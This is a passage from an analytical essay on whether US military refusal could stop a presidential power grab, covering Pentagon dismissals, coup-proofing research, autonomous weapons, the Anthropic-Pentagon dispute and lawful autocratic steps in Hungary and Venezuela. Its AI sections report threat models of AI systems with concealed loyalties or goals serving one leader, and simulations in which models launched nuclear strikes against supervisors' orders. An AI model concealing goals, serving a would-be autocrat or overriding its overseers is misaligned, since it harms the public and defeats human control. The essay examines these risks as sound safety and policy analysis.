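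Thousands of other military lawyers remain. The dismissals don't prove that their advice has changed, but these lawyers may now be slower to call a president's order illegal. If the chance of a clear legal warning in the example above fell from one half to one quarter, the chance of finding any three willing commanders would rise from 37% to 56%, even if no commander was replaced.

### Dismissals, blocked promotions and abolished posts since January 2025

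On 30 September 2026, Hegseth said that the Pentagon had eliminated roughly one in five generals and admirals during Trump's second term, "through firing or position cuts", according to CBS News' *Hegseth says generals who "clung to the woke department ... no longer work here"* (2026). Because this figure includes position cuts, it does not show that a fifth of senior officers were dismissed. ABC News' *Hegseth confirms the US military will cut 20% of its generals* (2026), which covers the same speech, also describes the cut as still under way. Hegseth had told the services to double an earlier 10% reduction in about 800 posts by 1 January 2027.

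The first round of cuts, in May 2025, targeted about nine four-star posts, 80 others and 33 in the National Guard, according to an Associated Press count (OPB, *Hegseth's plan to cut senior military jobs could hit more than 120*, 2025). It is unclear how far the services have got since. In December, neither they nor Hegseth's office would tell Myers whether the services were meeting the target (*Is the Defense Department really cutting 20% of its generals?*, 2026).

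Journalists have counted dismissals and blocked promotions separately. Axios' *Pentagon turmoil deepens as Hegseth consolidates control* (2026) cites counts by The Washington Post and The New York Times. *Hegseth Purges Seven More Officers Who Could Say No* (Shalev, 2026) cites a combined figure from the Times.

| What the count covers | Number | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Top officers dismissed under Hegseth | More than two dozen | September 2026 |
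| Officers he removed from promotion lists in 2026 | At least 45 | September 2026 |
| Generals and admirals he fired or whose promotions he blocked | More than 80, about one in ten | September 2026 |
| Posts that the services must abolish | 20% of about 800, or roughly 160 | Due by January 2027 |

These rows overlap, so adding them would count some officers twice. Their definitions also vary. *Hegseth is purging military leaders with little explanation* (The New York Times, November 2025) counted at least two dozen officers "fired or sidelined", which it called unprecedented in recent decades. The Post's similar figure ten months later doesn't mean the dismissals had stopped. Hegseth removed another senior officer, the Joint Staff's chief planner, in October 2026.

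Some promotion lists lost a much larger share of their names than others. Hegseth removed four of 29 officers from an Army one-star list and nine of 31 from the Navy's. Shalev reports that he also removed seven of 18 from an Army two-star list. Across all the services, Robinson (2026), in *Women’s Share of Top Military Promotions Falls as Hegseth Blocks Nominees*, counted 201 candidates for high rank by early August. Hegseth had by then blocked at least 40 more, about one in six of those who would otherwise have gone to the Senate.

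Turnover is greatest at the top. By September 2026, only the heads of the Marine Corps and the Space Force remained from the Joint Chiefs whom Hegseth inherited. But in a domestic power grab, the head of Northern Command would matter more than any of the Joint Chiefs. Neither Cook's list of departures nor Axios' *All of the top military leaders who have exited under Hegseth* (2026) includes anyone who held that post.

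### Is Hegseth selecting for personal loyalty?

Hegseth says the posts were abolished for efficiency. In May 2025 he compared the 17 four- and five-star officers who led 12 million troops in the Second World War with the 44 four-star officers for 2.1 million service members today. Axios' *Hegseth orders 20% cut to top military ranks* (2025) reported that he denied the cuts were "meant to punish high-ranking officers". His argument can justify abolishing posts, but not replacing the officers who hold them.

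Hegseth says that he aims to promote on merit and that earlier leaders promoted people to meet racial and gender quotas. PBS's *Army secretary's resignation adds to turmoil at Pentagon under Hegseth* replayed a clip from before he took office in which he said that any general involved in diversity programmes had to go. He has not explained most of the individual decisions. When the Pentagon or its officials have given a reason, it has often been a loss of confidence. *Senior US general fired, accused of leaking classified information* (Stewart, 2026) reports that the reason given for firing the chief planner, Lieutenant General Brett Sylvia, was an alleged leak of classified information.

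Several cases do suggest that the administration judged officers by their loyalty. General Timothy Haugh, the head of the National Security Agency, lost his job in April 2025 shortly after Laura Loomer, a far-right activist, urged Trump to fire him. Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse lost his job as head of the Defense Intelligence Agency after the agency reportedly produced an assessment of strikes on Iran that angered Trump. The Pentagon did not explain either dismissal. A US official told NPR (2026) that Hegseth was removing senior officers he considered ideologically incompatible. LaNeve's rise also fits this pattern, though defense secretaries have often promoted their military assistants.

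In *Loyalty in Crisis*, retired officers Adolph and Lawton go further, arguing that personal loyalty to the president is replacing accountability to institutions. Their evidence is mostly the dismissals and deployments themselves, which other motives could also explain.

The vetting of promotions looks more like a search for political embarrassment than a test of who would obey an illegal order. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that staff searched the internet for officers' old remarks about diversity and for signs that they had strongly urged troops to take the COVID vaccine. Officers who had commanded large ships were especially vulnerable because their sailors had photographed them at diversity events. One admiral lost a promotion after the searches turned up his 2021 speech at a Black History Month event. These officers were following Pentagon policy at the time, so their records are,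 if anything, evidence of obedience.

Ideology could still affect obedience indirectly. An officer who shares the president's politics may more readily believe that an election was stolen or that a protest is an insurrection, and so accept a legal justification that others would reject. The screening may therefore have little effect on whether officers refuse a blatantly illegal order, but make them less likely to refuse one whose legality is arguable.

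Even leaders Trump chose have resisted Hegseth. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll refused for months to remove the four names from the Army's list, and Caine lobbied for an admiral whom Hegseth would not promote. According to Axios, three regional commanders and the head of the Navy also recorded their opposition to longer Iran war deployments. A Pentagon spokesman called such objections "standard". These disputes concerned strategy and careers rather than illegal orders, but they show that a president's appointees aren't always compliant. Still, Hegseth got his way on the promotions, and Driscoll resigned in August 2026.

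The dismissals also affect officers who keep their jobs, because they have seen that disagreeing can get an officer dismissed. This probably matters most for early, private objections, which an officer can skip without doing anything illegal. It should matter less to a colonel who has to decide whether to fire on a crowd and could face a murder charge for doing so.

The record supports a moderate adjustment. Hegseth has selected for political and cultural conformity, and sometimes for personal trust, but there is no public evidence that he has tested officers' willingness to break the law. Most of the blocked promotions fit the weak screen in the earlier example better than the strong one. Forecasters should assume a considerably lower chance of refusal for a few top posts that Trump or Hegseth filled personally.

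### What research on coup prevention adds

Political scientists have mostly studied how rulers stop their armies from overthrowing them, which they call coup-proofing. In *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), Erica De Bruin examined counterbalancing, in which a ruler builds up presidential guards, militarised police or militias outside the regular army's command. Using data on security forces in 110 countries over fifty years, she found that coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance. A rival force gives the ruler someone to call on when the army rebels, and makes it harder for plotters to convince everyone that they have already won.

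Counterbalancing also carries risks. De Bruin found that resentment of a new force can provoke soldiers into attempting a coup, and that armed rivals make a coup attempt more likely to turn into civil war. An American president who built such a force could expect similar resentment, but American officers have no tradition of coups, so the main danger to the president might be leaks and open refusal.

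Purges instead change who commands the existing forces. *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* (Jun Koga Sudduth, 2017) found that dictators tend to purge rivals when they are least able to strike back, such as soon after a successful coup. So a purge can mean that a ruler feels safe. Turkey's president dismissed 149 generals and admirals, about four in ten, within two weeks of defeating the 2016 coup attempt. By comparison, Hegseth had fired or denied promotion to about one in ten in more than a year and a half.

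Selecting for loyalty can also weaken an army. In *The Dictator's Army* (2015), Caitlin Talmadge compared North and South Vietnam, and Iran and Iraq. She found that forces fought badly when their leaders promoted for loyalty, restricted training and kept tight central control. But an army that would lose a war may still be able to arrest unarmed politicians, so this weakness may not deter a leader who mainly wants power at home.

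Rulers also misjudge loyalty. President Salvador Allende of Chile made Augusto Pinochet head of the army in August 1973, believing he would defend the constitution, and Pinochet helped overthrow him less than three weeks later. Syria's Bashar al-Assad had more success at first, relying in 2011 on trusted units, including a division under his brother's control, and keeping many less reliable troops away from the protests. But when rebels attacked in late 2024, few soldiers were still willing to fight for him, and his army collapsed within two weeks.

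Most of this research concerns dictatorships and resistance to coups, so it doesn't give a refusal rate for the United States. Soldiers who will not overthrow a president may also be unwilling to help that president close Congress.

### Choosing other units or other agencies

A president can replace one unit with another without dismissing anyone. In October 2025, a federal judge temporarily blocked Trump from using Oregon's National Guard in Portland. Within a day, the administration was sending Guard members from California instead, until the judge blocked that too. It also sent Texas Guard members to Illinois over the Illinois governor's objections. In both cases the obstacle was a court or a governor rather than a soldier's refusal, but a president could get around a reluctant unit the same way.

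Civilian federal agents are another substitute, since the Posse Comitatus Act doesn't restrict them and they routinely make arrests. Congress gave Immigration and Customs Enforcement about $75 billion in July 2025, and the Department of Homeland Security said the following January that the agency had grown from 10,000 officers and agents to 22,000. That winter the government sent roughly 3,000 immigration agents to the Minneapolis area, where agents shot and killed two American citizens in January. Trump threatened to invoke the Insurrection Act, but the operation didn't depend on federal troops.

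A government can shape an agency like this faster than it can shape the army, because it can hire thousands of people at once and needs no promotion boards. But agents can resign without facing a court-martial, so they risk less by refusing. The federal government also had only about 137,000 officers who could carry guns and make arrests in 2020, across all its agencies, while states and cities had more than 700,000 police. Agents might be enough to detain particular officials or intimidate voters in one city, but they could not hold many resisting states without the army or the machines that might one day replace soldiers.

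### What career officers and lower ranks can still prevent

Career professionals still fill nearly all the vacancies, which limits what selection can do. New generals have usually served for more than twenty years, under presidents of both parties. Hegseth can remove names from a one-star list, but he cannot add someone the board rejected. The Navy resisted when his aides wanted it to form a new board and choose again.

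Career professionals won't necessarily refuse, and a president doesn't need to fill most vacancies with loyalists. If a plan depends on three posts, for example, it is enough to have willing professionals in those three.

A second reply is that a willing general still needs willing subordinates. The best evidence is from South Korea. Before declaring martial law, President Yoon had appointed fellow alumni of his high school as defence minister and head of military counterintelligence. Both supported him, but counterintelligence officers sent to take the election commission's servers held back after their own lawyers objected.

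The protection that lower ranks provide depends on how much a commander's support sways them. Suppose a willing general needs two of four battalions, and each battalion commander would independently refuse with probability 0.8. The general then has an 18% chance of getting enough battalions. If the general's backing reassures the battalion commanders and lowers their probability of refusing to 0.5, that chance rises to 69%. In Seoul, the chosen commanders could not get enough of their subordinates to follow them. In Beijing in 1989, the army whose general had refused entered the city under other officers.

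## Allowing for autonomous weapons and automated staff

Soldiers who refuse an order can stop a general who is willing to carry it out only while the general needs them. If machines could do the work of combat troops and software the work of headquarters staff, a president would no longer need the soldiers who might refuse, even if they were still serving. US forces are a long way from this in December 2026. None of their known weapons can hold a city without troops, and people still arm, repair and direct the machines. Automation has gone further in planning, targeting and surveillance, where it can reduce the number of people who learn of an order in time to object.

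### How AI could replace willing soldiers

Forethought's argument concerns AI and robots much more capable than today's. A leader has to earn soldiers' loyalty and can lose it, but developers could build loyalty to one person into an AI system and copy that system into every machine. The same technology could replace striking workers and even the leader's supporters, so a leader who needed allies to win power might not need them to keep it. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, which mass production might cut to less than $1. It accepts that building robots able to match people at every task would require significant technical progress.

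A leader might gain control of autonomous weapons openly. In one of Forethought's scenarios, tension with a rival country leads officials to buy robot soldiers in a hurry. The head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief, which sounds reasonable because human soldiers do too. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which comes first when the two conflict. Nobody has to be planning a coup at this stage. Years later, a president gives an illegal order and some of the robots carry it out.

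Hidden loyalties would be harder to notice. An AI system might follow the law in every test and still serve one person once the military relied on it. Researchers have already built models that conceal a goal until they have a chance to act on it, though only as demonstrations. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) explains why inspectors could struggle to rule this out. Under a Cold War missile treaty, inspectors could tell apart two missiles that looked identical by measuring the neutrons they gave off. No comparable measurement shows in advance whether an AI system will do something harmful.

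A group could also try to hack machines that the armed forces already own. AI has become much better at finding and exploiting software flaws, which is why the AI company Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026. But taking lasting control of many well-protected military systems is far harder than breaking into one network, and Forethought is considering a group with exclusive access to AI much more capable than its opponents' AI.

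### Why partial automation might be enough

Forecasters should start giving refusal less weight before an army is fully automated. Forethought points out that a few battalions have been enough for past coups when they could keep other forces from intervening. In the earlier example, where a plan needed three brigades and had only two, machines that did the work of one brigade would be enough if the other eight brigades stayed in barracks.

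Machines could also take over the tasks that soldiers are most likely to refuse. If machines fired on a peaceful crowd, a president might need soldiers only to guard federal buildings, and few of those soldiers would have legal grounds to refuse.

On the other hand, machines might make the rest of the army less passive. Soldiers stay out of coups partly because they don't want to shoot at other soldiers. A commander who would never attack another brigade might be willing to shoot down drones. Robots surrounding Congress would also be an obvious sign that something was wrong, and commanders could guess that their colleagues had noticed. This is a reason to take seriously Davidson's view that ordinary forces could later take back control from a partly automated army.

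### What American forces can do without people

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the Pentagon classifies these weapons mainly by the human operator's role. With a semi-autonomous weapon, a person chooses the target and the machine may do the rest. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets itself once someone has activated it, though a supervisor may be able to stop it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* warns that people routinely confuse these categories, so a headline about "autonomous weapons" may describe a drone that only flies itself.

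The autonomous weapons that American forces have used longest are defensive. The Navy's Phalanx gun, which entered service in 1980, can detect, track and shoot down an incoming missile on its own. Aegis warships and Patriot batteries have automatic modes for attacks that come too fast for people to handle. Some newer missiles and drones can search for a type of target that a person has specified. There is no public evidence that the United States has fielded a weapon that selects people to kill on its own.

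None of these weapons could police a city. Police have to find particular people, search buildings, make arrests, guard prisoners and staff checkpoints for weeks. An armed drone can watch a street and kill someone in it, but it can't remove a senator from a committee room. The remote-controlled robot that Dallas police used in 2016 also killed its target, a gunman, with explosives, and officers nearby directed it. A leader could terrify people with such machines, but would be relying on killing, the kind of act that soldiers and judges most easily recognise as illegal.

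Drones still reduce the number of people needed for violence at a distance. The boat strikes suggest that one small, willing team may be enough to carry it out.

"Unmanned" aircraft need a lot of people. The Air Force once estimated that keeping one Predator drone in the air around the clock took more than 150. Technicians repair and arm the aircraft, supply units deliver fuel and parts, specialists maintain the communications links, and commanders authorise missions. Cheaper drones need less maintenance, but the military still expects to need many people to run them. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth announced new job categories in every service for what he called "autonomous warfighters" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Repair crews who refused to work could eventually ground a drone fleet, but probably not on the first night, because many drones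 would already be fuelled and armed.

The Pentagon is spending heavily to reduce its reliance on older, crewed weapons. It asked Congress for $74 billion for drones and defences against them, roughly triple the previous level, according to Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026). It is also centralising control. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that in July Hegseth ordered the creation of a single manager for unmanned systems who reports directly to the Pentagon's leaders. He then announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes deadlines of 7 January 2027 for sending President Trump a nominee and 1 October 2027 for the command to begin limited operations.

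How much this command matters for refusal depends on powers that Congress hasn't settled yet. A Senate committee's draft describes a similar command that would train and equip forces but use them in operations "through other combatant commands". Under that draft, the head of Northern Command would still direct drones used in the United States. If the new commander could direct them without going through anyone else, he or she would become one of the few people who could decide the outcome of a power grab. According to the memo, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has if Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation.

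### What the weapons rules require

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and last known to have been revised in January 2023. It bans no particular weapon, as an official told Breaking Defense (2023) at the time of the revision. According to the department's summary, designers must let the people in charge of a weapon exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when it uses force, and the weapon must be shown to work under realistic conditions. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary can waive this review in an urgent case. Defensive weapons like the Phalanx are largely exempt.

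These rules are meant to stop a weapon from doing something its commander did not intend, so they offer little protection against a commander who intends to break the law to seize power. One obedient officer can supply the required human judgement, and thorough testing makes a weapon more dependable for whoever controls it. The directive also sets no limit on how many autonomous weapons one person may command.

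Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* recommends such a limit, along with requiring several people to authorise an attack and restricting where a weapon can operate. It also warns that the government could rescind the directive at any time, because Congress has not made it law.

On 5 June 2026 Trump told the Pentagon to rewrite the directive within 90 days to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. In a letter a week later, Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how he would manage the risks if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to use their judgement. The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement.

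Congress may put some of the rules into law. The Senate committee's defence bill would require that operators be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, stop it and take manual control, according to Liang (2026), *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The military would also have to keep records of how each weapon chose its targets. The House version leaves much more to the Pentagon, and Congress had not passed a final bill by early December. The provision on stopping a weapon is the important one for military refusal, which would still be possible if a sergeant supervising a group of drones could halt them, but much less so if only a distant headquarters could.

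### Fewer people who see an order

AI can do part of the work of the planners, intelligence analysts and lawyers who would normally see an order to detain members of Congress. Fujimoto and Benz describe software from defence contractors that assigns tasks to drones and proposes ways to attack a target. The Pentagon is also trying to connect every service's sensors and commanders in one network, with AI sorting the incoming information.

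The armed forces have already used general-purpose AI in real operations. They began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Forethought mentions reports that they used Claude in the raid that captured Venezuela's president and to help choose targets in the war with Iran. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reported that the military confirmed using such tools in that war but said people made the final decisions. The Pentagon is also testing AI in a routine office task, deciding what to classify, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026).

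Automating staff work may leave the final decision to a human but greatly reduce the number of people who see an order first. If 40 staff members work on an illegal plan, and each independently has a 5% chance of objecting in a way that alerts others, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. If AI reduces the staff to eight, the chance falls to 34%. The true effect could be smaller, because a planner who sees the whole operation is more likely to object than a clerk who is only asked to book buses. AI systems can also keep detailed records of what people asked them to do, which would help if Congress or a court could read them.

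Surveillance is probably the easiest part of a power grab to automate because it needs no robots. In 1989 East Germany's secret police employed about 91,000 people full time to watch a population of some 16 million. AI could search messages, camera footage and location records with a small fraction of that staff, though people would still have to make the arrests. Forethought worries that such surveillance would let a government prosecute its opponents on an unprecedented scale. It might also help a president guess which officers would obey, and so strengthen the weak screening described earlier.

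### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In January 2026 Hegseth told the Pentagon to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic had relaxed some terms for national security customers, but its contracts still ruled out using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives a chronology based on a later court opinion. On 24 February, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and demanded that the company accept the new terms by the 27th. Anthropic refused on the 26th. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and on 3 March Hegseth formally declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain.

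Anthropic argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that domestic mass surveillance would violate fundamental rights. The administration argued that a private company should not decide how the military fights, and Hegseth argued that Anthropic's restrictions could compromise military operations. A Pentagon spokesman said that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department had no interest in it, or in developing "autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement".

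So the two sides disagreed more about who should set the limits than about what the military should do now. Anthropic's terms would have ruled out two uses by contract, even if the government considered them legal. Under Hegseth's terms, the only limit is the law, and the government lawyers who approved the boat strikes are the first to interpret it.

The courts have split over the government's measures against Anthropic. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked them in March, in the *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*. In August she ruled that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she called the evidence behind the government's actions "slim". She struck down the designation under one law, along with Trump's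 ban and an order that had barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a second law, and on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority took seriously the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems, but the wider bans remain blocked. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, listed it as still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear it,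 because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

A company that refuses is in some ways like a general who refuses. Anthropic refused early and in public, which helped bring autonomous weapons to Congress's attention, but the Pentagon can buy AI from its competitors. Those competitors have also seen Anthropic lose business by refusing, by its own estimate billions of dollars' worth. The appeals court's reasoning could also discourage companies from building refusal into military AI. A buyer who wants the system to work every time may not distinguish a safeguard that stops an illegal operation from a fault that stops a legal one.

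### Obstacles to automation

American military systems are hard to control from a single point because they come from many manufacturers, run different software and often can't exchange data. A president with one obedient AI system would not automatically control the Navy's ships, the Army's drones and the Air Force's aircraft. The Pentagon's joint network is meant to remove these barriers, because they also make it harder to fight a war. Fujimoto and Benz note that in 2025 government auditors were still telling the Pentagon to create a framework for guiding investment in the network and measuring progress. The protection these barriers provide will weaken as the project succeeds, unless the designers deliberately keep some systems separate.

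The military also adopts technology slowly. In November 2026 the Senate Appropriations Committee complained of "the lagging pace of acquisitions and procurement of innovative technologies" in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. A new command that begins limited operations in October 2027 will still need to buy machines, train operators and learn to use them, and progress in AI software does not produce a factory that can build a million robots.

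Forethought replies that competition between countries could push armies to deploy AI before they have proper safeguards. There are signs of this pressure. The president called for speed in the order for a new directive, and Liang reports that the administration proposed cutting the budget of the Pentagon's independent testing office by two-thirds.

The slow-adoption argument is weaker for forecasts that look further ahead. Over the next two or three years, it is very hard to see how anyone could keep control of the United States without large numbers of soldiers or police. But Davidson's 10% estimate covers 30 years, during which AI could speed up the design of weapons and robots. Slow procurement in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that soldiers will still be necessary throughout that period.

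### Could AI systems refuse?

Automation might strengthen refusal if the machines would not carry out illegal orders. Forethought supports work on "law-following AI", which means training the AI systems that governments use to obey the law as well as their instructions. Such a system would have no career or pension to protect, and the threat of a court-martial wouldn't affect it. If everyone knew beforehand that every copy would refuse a certain order, there would be none of the uncertainty about others' actions that keeps reluctant commanders in their barracks.

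However, if thousands of machines run the same model and it misjudges an order, all of them will carry it out. Human commanders sometimes reach different conclusions, so one may refuse an order that nine others obey. Buying AI from several companies, which Forethought recommends, would restore some of this variety.

The hardest problem is who decides what is lawful in a constitutional crisis. Suppose a president declares a rebellion in three states after losing an election there, invokes the Insurrection Act and orders the military to detain officials who "obstruct federal law". The Justice Department writes an opinion that the order is legal. A judge blocks the order, and a higher court suspends the judge's ruling the next day.

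An AI system that accepts the Justice Department's opinion will make the arrests. One that follows the most recent court ruling will stop on Tuesday and start again on Wednesday. One that relies on its own reading of the Constitution might refuse throughout, but then its unelected developers would have helped settle the crisis in advance. Schake's objection to officers who judge lawful orders for themselves would also apply to them. The system would also depend on facts supplied by the people giving the orders, who could tell it that the officials were armed.

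Even without a crisis, it can be unclear whether a government action is lawful. In the Anthropic litigation, the government's designation of the company is for now unlawful under one statute and lawful under another, and the full appeals court may change the result again.

A short list of forbidden acts would avoid some of these difficulties. Developers could train military AI never to help fire on unarmed crowds, detain legislators on their way to a vote or seize ballots from the officials counting them. Forethought similarly suggests that, at a minimum, government AI should not help undermine the constitutional order, but admits that this is hard to assess. A list would work best against the blatantly illegal orders that human soldiers are also most likely to refuse. It would be less effective against arrests under a proclamation of doubtful legality, and a planner could divide a forbidden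 operation into small tasks that each look harmless. An AI system that handled all the tasks might recognise the pattern sooner than any one officer, but only if its developers had trained it to look for such patterns.

Broader rules also have drawbacks. A system that refused every domestic mission could not have helped clear the Capitol in January 2021. If the forces loyal to an elected government rely on AI that stops working whenever the law is in dispute, a small group of human plotters would benefit from the dispute, since a minority can win if everyone else stays passive.

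Training may also fail to produce the intended behaviour. Fujimoto and Benz describe simulated crises used to test twelve language models that are now several generations old. Some took catastrophic actions that nobody had asked for, including nuclear strikes that violated a supervisor's orders. A model that disobeys unpredictably is not a safeguard, because it may also disobey a lawful order to stand down.

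Finally, a president could order the military to retrain a model that refuses, or buy a different one. This would take time and need engineers, some of whom might refuse or tell Congress. Law-following AI is therefore more likely to delay a determined president than to stop one, unless Congress requires it and people outside the president's control can check that it is still in place. Forecasters should give it little weight until the military has adopted it and independent testers have tried to make it break the law.

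### Signs that dependence on soldiers is falling

The table lists developments that would justify giving less weight to refusal, and the people whose refusal would matter less if they happened.

| Sign | Position in early December 2026 | Whose refusal would matter less |
|---|---|---|
| Robots can search buildings and detain people | No known system can | Infantry and military police |
| The military uses armed drones against people in the US | No publicly known case | Troops who face crowds |
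| Drone fleets can operate for weeks without repair crews | They still need technicians and supplies | Maintenance and supply units |
| One headquarters can direct drones from every service | Planned command due in October 2027, with its powers unsettled | Commanders of separate units |
| One person can launch many autonomous weapons without a second approval | Directive 3000.09 sets no limit on numbers, and a rewrite is pending | Operators and their superiors |
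| AI does most planning and targeting | AI assists, and the Pentagon says people make the final decisions | Staff officers and military lawyers |
| Suppliers cannot restrict how the military uses their AI | Pentagon policy since January 2026, with litigation continuing | AI companies and their employees |
| Military AI puts the president's orders above the law | No public evidence of this | Almost everyone in the chain of command |

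## Checking whether refusal would come in time

For refusal to work as a backstop, soldiers must also refuse in time. A leader who takes power gradually and by legal means may not need to give them a questionable order for years. By then, the courts and legislators who could have supported a refusal may have lost their power. On the other hand, the prospect of refusal may have an effect much earlier, by deterring a leader from ever giving such an order.

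### Taking power by lawful steps

Some elected leaders use their mandates to dismantle a constitutional system through the law itself. Kim Lane Scheppele (2018) calls this "autocratic legalism," a phrase she took from the political scientist Javier Corrales (2015), who wrote about the "use, abuse, and non-use" of law in Venezuela. President Hugo Chávez had parliament pass laws giving him new powers, reinterpreted old laws to suit himself, and left laws unenforced when they stood in his way.

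Each step tends to resemble something healthy democracies also do. The governments of Turkey and Hungary, for example, added judges to their constitutional courts while giving those courts many more cases to hear. Critics could not easily tell whether the leaders were packing the courts or helping them handle the extra cases. Scheppele writes that leaders of this kind arrive with "a phalanx of lawyers" instead of soldiers.

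Hungary is the clearest example. In 2010 Viktor Orbán's party won 68% of the seats in parliament with 53% of the vote, enough to change the constitution at will. His government wrote a new constitution and new election laws, and took control of the constitutional court within three years. It also lowered the retirement age for judges, which opened up nearly half of the leadership posts in the lower courts. None of these steps required troops to act against a court, the parliament or voters, so even principled officers would have had no order to refuse.

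Orbán's rule also ended without military action when Hungarian voters removed him in April 2026 after 16 years in power, as Marsden (2026) noted in testimony for the US House of Representatives. Voters can therefore sometimes end a power grab that soldiers cannot stop.

### When Venezuelan soldiers first had something to refuse

Venezuela went further than Hungary, and its leaders did eventually need force.

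| Date | Step | What it asked of soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | An assembly dominated by Chávez's supporters writes a constitution with a stronger presidency and no senate | Nothing |
| April 2002 | Chávez orders a military plan into effect as a huge march approaches his palace | To control the crowd, the first clear order they could have refused |
| 2004 | Parliament enlarges the supreme court from 20 judges to 32 | Nothing |
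| From December 2015 | The supreme court disables a parliament that the opposition has just won | Nothing |
| 2017 | Mass protests follow | To suppress them, which the National Guard, a branch of the armed forces, did |

The first clear order came more than three years after Chávez took office. By then, his supporters had won 95% of the seats in the constitutional assembly with 60% of the vote, under rules he had designed. At about noon on 11 April 2002, he raised Plan Ávila with his most senior general, according to a chronology published by Cubaencuentro. Troops had killed hundreds of people under this military contingency plan in 1989. General Manuel Rosendo, who would have had to carry out the plan, refused. About 19 people died in shooting around the march that afternoon, and that evening army commanders announced they no longer recognised the president's authority, according to a case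 record published by the human rights group CEJIL.

The refusal then became part of a coup. Caracas Chronicles' *Six years on* (2008), which relays the account of a general in the cabinet, describes how army leaders improvised all night and lost control to a smaller group of plotters. A business leader, Pedro Carmona, declared himself president and moved against the national assembly and the supreme court. ADST's *Ousted from Office for 47 Hours* (2022) recounts that he had too little support and that Chávez returned to power after 47 hours. The coup gave Chávez a good reason to remove disloyal officers.

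The generals refused too late to save the old constitution, but before most Venezuelans agreed that Chávez had become a dictator. No court ruling or vote backed them, and their refusal did not support any lawful outcome, whereas the soldiers in Seoul gained time for an assembly that could vote. The people who replaced Chávez were worse for democracy than he was.

The next large test came in 2017, and the armed forces mostly obeyed. In a chapter of *When Democracy Breaks*, Corrales argues that a president who has captured the courts and the electoral authorities can move from partial to full authoritarianism if the ruling party can also draw on coercive institutions. His draft of the chapter adds that Venezuela's ruling party had captured the coercive apparatus too. An officer who considered refusing in 2017 faced superiors loyal to the president and a supreme court that sided with him.

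Delay therefore makes refusal less likely as well as less useful. Each lawful step can put a statute or court ruling behind an order that would once have been manifestly unlawful. Scheppele estimates that the force underlying such a system takes a bit more than a decade to become openly visible. A forecaster who assumes that officers will still have today's courts, laws and colleagues when the final order comes will give refusal too much weight.

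### A disputed American election

An American president could not easily copy Orbán's new constitution, because an amendment needs the approval of three-quarters of the states. A crisis is more likely to arise over an election. Finkelstein and Fissell (2026), in *What Might “Cheating” in an Election Look Like*, consider the worst case, in which a president uses the military to influence or control an election. The president might order troops to the polls to intimidate voters or, at the extreme, declare martial law and delay or stop the vote in some places.

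Those orders would at least give soldiers something to refuse, but a slower crisis might not do so in time. Suppose a president's party narrowly loses an election that depends on two states. In the first week the president blames foreign hackers, and federal agents with a warrant take ballots from one county. In the second week crowds gather, and troops arrive to guard a federal building next to a counting centre. In the third week the state cannot finish its recount without the missing ballots. Only then does an officer receive an order to keep election officials out of the counting centre. Refusing that order would keep the centre open but would not return the ballots.

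The first step has a precedent. According to The Washington Spectator, federal agents have already raided a county election office and taken its ballots. For the second step, the government could invoke a "protective power", which *The Military and Elections, Part II* (Orpett, Roberts and Voss, 2026) describes as a claimed constitutional authority to use troops to protect federal property, staff and functions. Read broadly, this power could justify sending soldiers to "protect" postal workers who handle mail-in ballots. The courts have not settled how far it goes.

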